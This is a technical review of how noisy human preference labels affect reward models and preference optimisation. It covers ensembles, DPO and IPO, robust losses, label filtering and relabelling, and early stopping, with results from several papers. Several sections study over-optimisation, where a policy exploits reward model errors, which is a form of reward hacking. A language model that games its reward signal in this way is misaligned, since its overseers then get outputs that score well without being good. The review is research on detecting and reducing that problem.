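Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of clean and noisy labels on a language model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% reversed, and used those models to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The gold model then graded the language model's responses. Only the labels differed between the two versions, so the experiment isolates the effect of noise, including how optimisation magnifies it.

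With clean labels, best-of-n sampling rarely caused visible over-optimisation, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. Reversing a quarter of the labels made over-optimisation much easier to see. Validation loss wasn't useful for predicting it. Among five reward models trained on the same clean labels with different random seeds, the one with the highest validation loss didn't over-optimise, while some with lower losses did.

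Coste and colleagues wanted to know whether an ensemble of these five models would be safer than a single one. They tried three ways of combining the scores:

- taking the average
- taking the minimum
- taking the average and subtracting a multiple of the variance between the five scores.

If one of five models overestimates a bad response by 10 points and the others score it correctly, the average is 2 points too high but the minimum is still right. In best-of-n sampling, averaging prevented over-optimisation with clean labels but not with noisy ones, while the other two methods prevented it with both.

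The five reward models disagreed much more when their labels were noisy, even before Coste and colleagues trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When PPO maximised the average score, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times, so the language model was moving towards responses whose scores depended on chance differences in reward model training. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

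PPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With noisy labels and a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, and this held back performance considerably. A weight of 0.01 was enough when the reward was either the minimum score from several reward models or their average score with a penalty for variance. Results were similar with 35% of labels reversed.

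How much the ensembles helped depends on the measure. In best-of-n sampling, they raised the gold score over that of the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score's zero point is set by convention. The effect of noise looks much smaller when measured by win rate. After PPO, responses obtained using the ensemble's minimum score beat those from single models 59.4% of the time with clean labels and 62.2% with noisy ones, with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

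The ensemble's advantage may also be greater with larger reward models. With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, the ensemble's minimum beat single models 58.8% of the time for reward models with 7 million parameters, 58.3% for 44 million and 71.2% for 1.3 billion. Perhaps each of the largest models had fitted more chance patterns that the others had not, and the ensemble removed their effect. But the win rate did not jump between the two larger sizes with PPO, and win rates for the largest models are available only for noisy labels. The larger reward models also performed better overall, despite the noise.

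The five models in the ensemble can share errors because they all learned from the same reversed labels. Their seeds changed only the starting scoring head and the order of the data. If all five memorised the same wrong label, they would agree on the resulting error, and neither the minimum nor the variance penalty would correct it.

### Scores that grow too large

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace over-optimisation to the backbone's final output, called the hidden state. A linear scoring head multiplies this list of numbers by a list of weights, so

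score = (length of the weights) × (length of the hidden state) × cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The weights' length stayed close to 1 during training. The model therefore widened its margins mainly by changing the hidden states, and the differences between those of chosen and rejected responses became larger and more uneven. An unfamiliar response with an unusually long hidden state can then get an extreme score, which is the kind of error that optimisation seeks out.

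Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a small multiple of

(average score of all responses in the batch)²

to the training loss. They trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs, using another reward model as the gold standard, and tested them on new prompts and on responses from language models absent from the training data. The regularised models agreed best with the gold model in all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses. When they used the rewards to train a language model, the gold score levelled off halfway through with the standard reward model but kept rising with the regularised one.

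Hong and colleagues' results are more convincing than their explanation, which is that the penalty restrains extreme scores. The penalty depends only on the batch average, so a pair with scores of 10 and −10 adds nothing to it, despite a margin of 20. Its gradient pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, which has no direct effect on any margin. The penalty can stop scores from drifting up or down together, and this may indirectly keep the hidden states shorter. In another of their tests, removing the overall size of the two scores from the loss made the reward model worse in every setting, which also counts against a simple explanation based on size.

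On RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style. It lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 81.9% on pairs where the better answer had it, and overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% and 70.0%). The reward model seems to have relied less on style. A language model trained with the regularised reward also wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Hong and colleagues added no label noise, so their work is evidence about distribution shift and style. We can't tell from it whether the penalty reduces noise fitting.

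### Why DPO can ignore its own safeguard

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, because the language model is itself the preference model. Training starts from a reference model, and it should raise the probability of preferred responses without moving too far from that starting point. For a pair with chosen response A and rejected response B, let

h = log(π(A)/π(B)) − log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)),

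where π(A) is the probability that the trained model writes A and π_ref(A) is the reference model's probability. The number h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards A. The DPO loss is

−log σ(τh).

This is the usual log loss with a margin of τh, where τ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. In theory, the best model for a given reward multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's. A larger τ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference if Δ is finite.

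As with a reward model, a single label per pair makes the best-fitting Δ infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the best-fitting language model then never writes B, whatever the value of τ. If 80% of people prefer A, the correct Δ is 1.39, and with τ = 0.1 the odds should shift by a factor of about a million, whereas the best fit to a single label shifts them infinitely. A stronger pull (a larger τ) slows the drift but doesn't limit it. To reach a probability of 0.99 for the label, h must be 46 when τ is 0.1 and 4.6 when τ is 1.

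They suggest that RLHF may be safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model and stop training it before its scores become extreme. Training the language model then weighs the penalty for moving away from the reference model against a finite reward. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and they acknowledge that developers can also stop DPO early.

### What IPO changes

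Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that the model's responses beat those of a fixed comparison model, minus τ times the distance from the reference model. IPO values each percentage point of that probability equally, whereas DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, so raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the ideal IPO model multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(p/τ), where p is the response's chance of beating the comparison model. Since p can't exceed 1, the penalty for moving away from the reference model always has an effect. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same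 reason for expecting less over-optimisation from IPO.

For a labelled pair, the IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

Training now has a target, which is h = 5 when τ = 0.1. At that target, the odds of A over B are about 148 times higher than in the reference model, and raising h further increases the loss.

IPO sets the same target for a clear preference, a near tie and a flipped label. If many people judged a pair and 55% chose A, the average IPO loss would be lowest at h = 0.5, which raises the odds by a factor of only 1.6. With only one label for the pair, a flexible model can raise the odds by the full factor of 148. IPO therefore limits how confidently a model fits an accidental label but doesn't stop the model from fitting it.

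A fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the trained model can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected response if the reference model favours it strongly enough. With τ = 0.1, this happens when the reference odds are more than 148 to 1 against the chosen response. Long responses can easily reach such odds because their probabilities are products over hundreds of words. This is a drawback when the label is right, but it usefully keeps a wrong label from reversing a correct preference.

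IPO's pull is also incomplete. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, not the probability of either one. If both become 1,000 times less likely, h stays the same, and the lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the ideal IPO model is unique, but their proof covers all the responses that the comparison model could write, and a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them.

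They tested IPO on simple problems with a handful of fixed actions. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) reported less encouraging results from training language models with DPO and IPO on 86,000 preference examples from an arithmetic puzzle. IPO's accuracy depended less on the strength of the pull, while DPO needed a strong pull to remain stable. Neither method improved performance on unfamiliar puzzles. The experiment didn't vary label noise, so it shows only that IPO is easier to tune.

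### How much noise can preference optimisation tolerate?

The guarantee by Im and Li for data in two clusters also covers IPO and a related method called SLiC, which stops widening a margin once it is large enough. When its conditions hold, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant, d is the number of values in the hidden state and γ measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. With d = 512, the exponential factor is 0.00004 for γ = 0.5 but 0.47 for γ = 0.125, where the guarantee says very little. Looser clusters also need more labels to withstand the same flip rate, about 12 times as many in this example if we ignore logarithms.

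The proof assumes that training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. This is realistic for short fine-tuning, but it excludes cases where DPO keeps widening its margins. The proof also treats each answer as a single token, the unit of text a language model writes at each step.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's agree-or-disagree statements, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates on statements about a willingness to make "acausal trades", whose two clusters were far apart, than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, whose clusters were closer. They found similar trends when they made labels less reliable on close pairs instead of flipping them at random. DPO, IPO and SLiC also gave similar results, which isn't surprising because ranking accuracy depends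 only on which answer the model favours, and IPO mainly limits how strongly it favours that answer.

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three models, was the least robust to noise on both sets of statements, and the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model was the most robust. The distance between the clusters followed the same order. This fits the idea that a better starting model makes the true pattern easier to learn, though three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of earlier training.

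These experiments isolate label noise well because the flip rate varies while the statements stay the same. But they provide little evidence about over-optimisation. The new statements resemble the training ones and each has only two possible answers, so training can't find a strange response that scores highly. A model that tolerates 30% flipped labels on this task might still write much worse open-ended answers after training on equally noisy preferences.

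## Which remedies reduce noise fitting, and what do they cost?

Developers can reduce noise fitting by changing the loss, the training pairs, the model's capacity or the labels. Only better labels add information about what people want. The other remedies rely on assumptions about which labels are wrong or how simple the true pattern is.

### Changing the loss

The standard log loss always rewards a larger margin. Label smoothing removes that incentive by treating each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. For a pair with margin m,

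loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of 1 − ε. The margin m is then ln((1 − ε)/ε), which for ε = 0.1 is ln 9, or about 2.2. Margins above this raise the loss.

Like IPO, label smoothing limits how confidently a model fits an accidental label but doesn't stop the model from fitting it. In the earlier example, where a model memorised single labels for pairs with a true preference of 0.6, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the loss on new labels from 2.2 to 1.16, far above the 0.69 from predicting 0.5 for every pair. Reducing the loss to 0.69 would require ε = 0.48, which would also leave the model with almost no confidence about clear pairs.

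The flip-corrected loss tries to undo the flips. Write ℓ(m) for the standard loss, −log σ(m), and suppose labels flip at a known rate r. Then

corrected loss = ((1 − r)ℓ(m) − rℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2r).

With probability 1 − r, a label is correct and contributes this amount. With probability r, it is flipped and contributes the same expression with m and −m swapped. In the average, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and exactly ℓ(m) remains, so with unlimited data the model learns what it would have learned from clean labels.

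At a flip rate of 0.1, the correction gives the loss on the recorded label a weight of 1.125 and the loss on the flipped label a weight of −0.125. At 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2. At a margin of zero, each label's gradient is then five times as large as under the standard loss, whether the label is right or wrong. The correction removes the bias, so the average gradient is the same as with clean labels, but the variance is 25 times that of the standard loss. The correction adds no information, and it increases the variance most when the labels are least reliable.

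The negative weight is a bigger problem for a flexible model. As the margin grows, 3ℓ(m) approaches zero while −2ℓ(−m) keeps falling by about 2 for each extra point of margin. The loss has no lower limit, so training pushes a model that can fit each pair separately even harder than before to memorise its labels. Overestimating the flip rate has a similar effect on clear pairs, however many labels there are. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.4, the average loss on a unanimous pair is 2ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m), which also falls without limit.

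A safer correction applies the flips to the model's prediction. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability q, that label should appear with probability (1 − r)q + r(1 − q), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a loss that differs from this one only by a constant, for both reward models and DPO, in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. The loss on any label is at most −log r, which limits the penalty for leaving a suspicious label unfitted. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, the correction cuts the flipped pairs' share of the gradient weight from 69% to 41%.

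Wang and colleagues also prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm if every pair has a certain winner. This would be useful because developers rarely know the true rate, but the result can fail when people disagree about which response is better. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, nobody makes a mistake, and the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.4. The loss is then lowest when the model gives A a 100% chance of being preferred, rather than 60%.

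Symmetric losses don't need a flip rate at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m), for which K = 1. If a model's average loss on clean labels is R, its average loss on randomly flipped labels is

(1 − r)R + r(K − R) = rK + (1 − 2r)R.

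For any flip rate below one half, the model with the lowest loss on noisy labels therefore also has the lowest loss on clean labels. Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising such a loss ranks responses correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough for the trained language model to improve on its starting point.

The proof requires unlimited data covering every pair of responses, and error rates below one half. One of the paper's examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, violates the second condition because that annotator is wrong every time GPT-3.5's answer is better.

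The table compares these losses for an assumed flip rate (or smoothing rate) of 0.1. The weights show how strongly a label pulls the margin in its own direction, and a negative weight means the loss pulls the margin back. The last column assumes unlimited labels and no actual flips.

| Loss | Weight of a label the model agrees with (margin 3) | Weight of a label it contradicts (margin −3) | Best prediction for a true preference of 0.6 |
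|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Flip-corrected | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.625 |
| Flips applied to the prediction | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The sigmoid loss gives a contradicted label no extra weight but loses all information about preference strength. Label smoothing is the only one of the five remedies that sets a finite margin for a pair with a single label.

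In practice, smoothing and flip correction have barely improved reward models. Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on a set of Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses from a language model, and GPT-5 compared that choice with an ordinary response from the same language model. The average win rate was 75.5% with the standard loss, 75.7% with smoothing, 75.7% with flip correction and 79.4% with their own loss.

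With DPO the differences were much larger. Flip correction raised the average win rate from 71.4% to 84.7%, and the paper's own loss raised it to 85.9%. Resistance to the added flips can't explain all of the improvement. On the summaries, flip correction raised the win rate from 72.2% to 85.9% even with no added flips, whereas flipping 20% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate by only 7.6 points. Either the original summary labels are very noisy or these losses change DPO in ways that have little to do with noise.

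### Choosing which labels to trust

All of these losses treat every pair alike, although some labels are much more doubtful than others. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find the doubtful ones. The team estimated the preference strength of each pair in Anthropic's data by averaging the margins from ten reward models. On the validation set, GPT-4's judgments matched 95.6% of the labels in the group with the highest average margin, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the most negative group. Reversing the labels in the most negative group would therefore make about 84% of them match GPT-4's judgments, so the team tried reversing or smoothing doubtful labels instead of discarding them.

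A simpler remedy is to discard pairs whose two answers get similar scores. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, ranked the pairs by the size of the difference between the two answers' scores, and trained a new reward model on only the top-ranked pairs. Keeping 40–60% of the pairs worked best. GPT-4 rated the answers of a Llama 2 model trained with the new reward model above the human-chosen answers 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.1% when the reward model was trained on all the pairs. For Mistral, the win rate rose from 64.3% to 75.0%. These results are for the best of several cut-offs, each tested on 512 prompts, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

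This filter removes near ties more than mislabeled pairs. It ignores the direction of the difference, so a pair stays in the data with its label unchanged even when the model's prediction strongly contradicts that label. That may partly explain why accuracy on held-out labels barely changed. The filtered models did become more confident, which Lin and colleagues count as an improvement. But a model that never trains on near ties gets little training signal to predict 0.5 for them.

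A model that filters its own training data can also preserve its mistakes, because when it misjudges a pair early on, it discards the label that would have corrected it. To avoid this, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, train two reward models side by side, a method they call collaborative reward modelling. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels it gives the highest probability, and the other model trains on that selection. Each model keeps a share of pairs equal to one minus the estimated flip rate, and training starts with easier pairs. The method did worse when each model trained on its own selection.

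With 40% of the labels flipped, the method raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 68.2%. Most of the gain was on RewardBench. With Anthropic's training data, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4%, but it raised accuracy on Anthropic's own test labels only from 60.0% to 61.1%. Noise in the test labels shrinks the measured gain, but about 44% of them would have to be flipped to shrink a 10-point gain to 1.1 points. Perhaps the filter mostly keeps clear pairs, like those in RewardBench.

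In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. A small logistic model predicts the rate from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their DPO rewards. That rate replaces r in the loss that applies flips to the prediction. If the rate exceeds one half, the label counts as evidence for the response it marks as rejected.

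On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, this method reached 70.8% accuracy with a 1-billion-parameter model, while ordinary DPO fell to 51.9%. The test was unusually favourable because the flips followed a logistic rule based on the same kinds of features the method uses. Accuracy was higher with 40% flipped than with 10% (67.2%), perhaps because more flips made the rule easier to learn. Errors by tired or confused annotators are unlikely to follow such a regular rule.

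*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds the possibility that a pair is a tie. It uses the current DPO margin to divide each pair's weight among three cases: the label is right, the label is reversed, or neither response is clearly better. The loss raises the margin for the first case, lowers it for the second and pulls it towards zero for the third. The method is called posterior label correction because it re-estimates whether a label is right after taking other evidence into account. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and later corrections have less effect when the evidence is unclear.

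Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next best method. Most of the benefit came from reversing labels. In a smaller test on four benchmarks, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the reversal option, but only to 57.6% without the tie option.

The method compares each margin with a running average, so it flags possible reversals rather easily. Even a label that agrees with the model, and so has a positive margin, can count as suspicious if that margin is below average. In one test with only 5% of labels deliberately reversed, 26.5% of the total weight went to reversal. Cho and colleagues warn that these weights don't estimate how many labels are wrong, but they do determine how the model trains. The tie weight is also only a weak sign of real disagreement. On MultiPref,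 it averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties.

Pan and colleagues, whose estimate of the noise in SHP was so high, check each label against the model's predictions for similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest overall matching between two sets. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

(squared distance between the embeddings of i and j) + (loss of prediction j on label i).

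SelectiveRM matches labels with the model's predictions for similar responses. Labels that conflict with all of those predictions match poorly, so it leaves out the worst matches and trains on the rest. It uses Cleanlab's noise estimate to decide what fraction of the data to match. With 20% of HelpSteer's labels flipped, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error on clean labels from 0.083 to 0.063, while the best of 15 rival methods reached 0.066. The matching takes more computation than ordinary training, since a batch of 512 responses has about 262,000 possible matches.

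Several of these papers include label smoothing and flip correction as baselines. The table shows three results with 40% of the labels flipped. The models and measures differ between rows, so results can only be compared within a row.

| Test | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Flip correction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: average accuracy of reward models | 63.4% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |
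| Xu and colleagues: DPO accuracy on UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Wang and colleagues: reward model win rate on summaries | 69.1% | 69.9% | 68.6% | 77.5% |

In every row, the method that the paper proposes performs best, and the three papers don't test their methods against one another. A random flip rate of 40% is also extreme, since it leaves only 4% of the information in the labels. With 20% flipped, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between the standard loss (67.8%) and their method (74.2%), but flip correction now helped a little (70.0%).

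Win rates can change little even when label noise greatly reduces accuracy. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, flipping 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reduced ordinary DPO's accuracy almost to chance, but its win rate against the starting model only fell from 67.0% to 64.4%. A judge may reward changes in length or style that training produces regardless of which response is labeled as better.

### What a confident filter deletes

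The most serious objection to these filters is that a label can be improbable without being wrong. In Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists. Suppose every annotator chooses consistently and without error. A reward model with no information about the annotator gives the list a probability of 0.82, so every label from the minority looks like an error. A filter that removes the least probable 18% of these labels removes exactly the minority's choices, and the retrained model gives the list a probability close to 1. Reversing the labels is worse, because it records the minority as preferring lists.

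Shortcuts survive filtering for the same reason. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 80% of the time in pairs where it is the worse one. A model that has learned this habit assigns low probability to the 20% of labels that favor the better response. After the filter deletes them, all the remaining labels for those pairs favor the longer response. Accuracy on ordinary held-out labels may not fall.

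Adding more models doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. Two reward models trained on the same data are unlikely to memorise all the same random errors, but both will learn that annotators like long answers. Optimal transport has the same weakness, because similar responses get the same biased labels, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors look systematic. Checking the results with GPT-4 isn't conclusive either, since it may share the bias. Lin and colleagues may have seen this problem when they filtered too heavily. Win rates fell, and they suspect that the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference.

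Filters of this kind are best suited to catching random labeling mistakes on pairs that are easy to judge because there are many similar labels to compare against. They are least suited to questions of taste, where an unusual label may be the only record of what some people want.

### Restricting the model

A developer can also keep all the labels and make the accidental ones harder to fit. Early stopping does this by exploiting the order in which a model learns. In linear regression trained by gradient descent, the share of a pattern that the model has learned after t steps is about

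1 − e^(−ηvt),

where η is the learning rate and v is how much the pattern varies across the training pairs. By the time the model has learned 99% of a pattern with a variance of 1, it has learned only 4.5% of one with a variance of 0.01. Much of what distinguishes one mislabelled pair from the others varies this little, so stopping early leaves most of it out.

Stopping training early also leaves out real patterns that are rare. If one response in a hundred contains dangerous advice, the feature that identifies it may vary as little as one that matches the labels only by chance. Stopping early enough to exclude the chance feature would then also exclude the real one, which may be what the developer most wants the model to learn.

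A validation set with noisy labels can still help choose when to stop training, but flipped labels make differences between checkpoints harder to see. If 25% of the validation labels are flipped, a two-point fall in true accuracy appears as a one-point fall in measured accuracy, which is about the standard error for 2,000 pairs.

Penalties on large weights also suppress rare patterns. An L1 penalty, the kind that raised accuracy on SHP by about a point, keeps a weight at zero unless moving it reduces the loss faster than the penalty grows. Suppose one feature appears in every pair and moves the preference probability from 0.5 to 0.51, while another appears in 1% of pairs and moves it to 0.95. At zero weight, the average loss has a slope of 0.01 for the common feature and 0.0045 for the rare one. A penalty strength of 0.005 keeps the common feature and drops the rare one, although the rare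 one would reduce the loss about 25 times as much. Rescaling the features to have equal variance would fix this, but the model would also fit more rare features that match the labels by chance.

Freezing the backbone stops training from creating new features that fit individual labels. The protection this gives depends on the scoring head, since even a linear head can memorise thousands of random labels. The SelectiveRM experiments used a three-layer head with 4,096 inputs and about a million weights. That head could probably have memorised all of HelpSteer, so much of the protection must have come from early stopping.

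A larger frozen backbone doesn't necessarily increase error when the training labels are noisy. Pan and colleagues trained heads of this design on a safety dataset with noisy labels, using frozen Qwen backbones. With ordinary training, the squared error on clean labels fell from 0.087 with 7 billion parameters to 0.083 with 14 billion and 0.078 with 72 billion.

A frozen backbone may only weakly represent something people care about. The earlier comparison between 32 simple features and full reward models suggests that this risk depends on the dataset. A frozen backbone with a penalised linear head is probably a sensible default for a few thousand labels. With hundreds of thousands, training the whole model for a single pass is likely to lose less information about people's preferences.

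### Paying for better labels

Repeated judgements give direct evidence about preference strength, but they are expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a preference probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required.

For training, money is often better spent on labelling new pairs than on relabelling the same ones. If 25% of labels are flipped, a majority vote of three carries about 47% of the information in a clean label, by the squared-shrinkage rule. Three labels on three different pairs carry 25% each, or 75% in total, so majority voting loses more than a third of the information the labels could provide about patterns that many pairs share.

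Keeping the vote counts avoids much of this waste and also helps limit the margins the model learns. A two-to-one vote has a best-fitting margin of ln 2, or 0.69, whereas a single label has no finite best-fitting margin. If each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring one response, three votes are unanimous only 28% of the time, so most such pairs have a finite best-fitting margin.

Repeat labeling is most useful when a filter flags a label for deletion. If the original annotator makes the same choice again some weeks later, the label probably records a real preference and should stay. This requires one extra label for each flagged pair, which is far less work than relabeling the whole dataset.

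Graded judgements take even less extra work to collect, because many annotators already say whether a response is much better or slightly better. Even without such ratings, a fast choice may indicate a strong preference. *ResponseRank* learns from signals like these without assuming they have a fixed scale. It groups comparisons for which the signal should be consistent, such as those by one annotator, since some people choose more slowly than others. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest apparent preference and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking.

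For two comparisons with margins s₁ and s₂, where the signal says that the first preference is stronger, the model maximises

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero, which every real margin should exceed. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes σ(s₁), the Bradley–Terry model. If the stronger preference has a margin of 3 and the weaker one a margin of 1, the formula gives 0.62. If the model reverses the margins, the formula gives 0.11, whereas Bradley–Terry training treats the two cases alike.

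This specifies which preferences should be stronger, but it doesn't cap the margins. The expression keeps rising if both margins grow and the gap between them widens, so a flexible model can still become far too confident.

In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the strength signal. The language-model experiments, which used agreement between annotators as the signal, are harder to interpret because a control with random strength signals also beat a baseline on the dataset's own test, though not on an outside benchmark. Some of the improvement on that test may therefore come from the ranking loss itself and not from knowing which preferences are strong.

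Response times can also mislead because annotators who click without reading are fast, so a careless label can look like a very strong preference. Grouping by annotator helps with people who are always quick, but not with someone who starts rushing when tired.

The table lists each remedy's assumptions, what a developer needs to use it, and where it is likely to fail.

| Remedy | Assumption | Information needed | Likely failure |
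|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Every label is equally doubtful | A smoothing rate | The model still memorises labels, and clear preferences look weaker |
| Flip-corrected loss | All labels flip at the same rate | An accurate flip rate | The rate is high or overestimated, or the model can fit each pair separately |
| Flips applied to the prediction | Every pair has a certain winner | A rough upper limit on the flip rate | Many pairs are near ties |
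| Symmetric loss | Labels are right more often than wrong | No flip rate | Preference strength matters |
| Filtering or relabelling by estimated strength | A confident model is more reliable than a label | A trained reward model | Minority preferences and shared shortcuts |
| Collaborative reward modelling | Two models make different mistakes | A flip rate and a second model | Both models learn the same bias |
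| Separate flip rate for each pair | Errors depend on known features | Features that predict errors | Errors have other causes |
| Posterior label correction | The DPO margin reveals reversed labels | A warm-up period and several tuned settings | Correct labels have below-average margins |
| Optimal transport | Similar responses deserve similar labels | Embeddings and a noise estimate | Errors are systematic |
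| Early stopping | Training finds real patterns before accidents | A validation set | Important patterns are rare |
| Penalties, frozen backbones and small heads | A few existing features explain preferences | A suitable backbone and penalty strength | People care about something the backbone represents weakly |
| Repeated judgements | Repeats are independent | A larger budget and annotator identities | People remember their earlier answers |
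| *ResponseRank* | Fast or unanimous choices are strong ones | Response times, ratings or several annotators | Careless choices are also fast |
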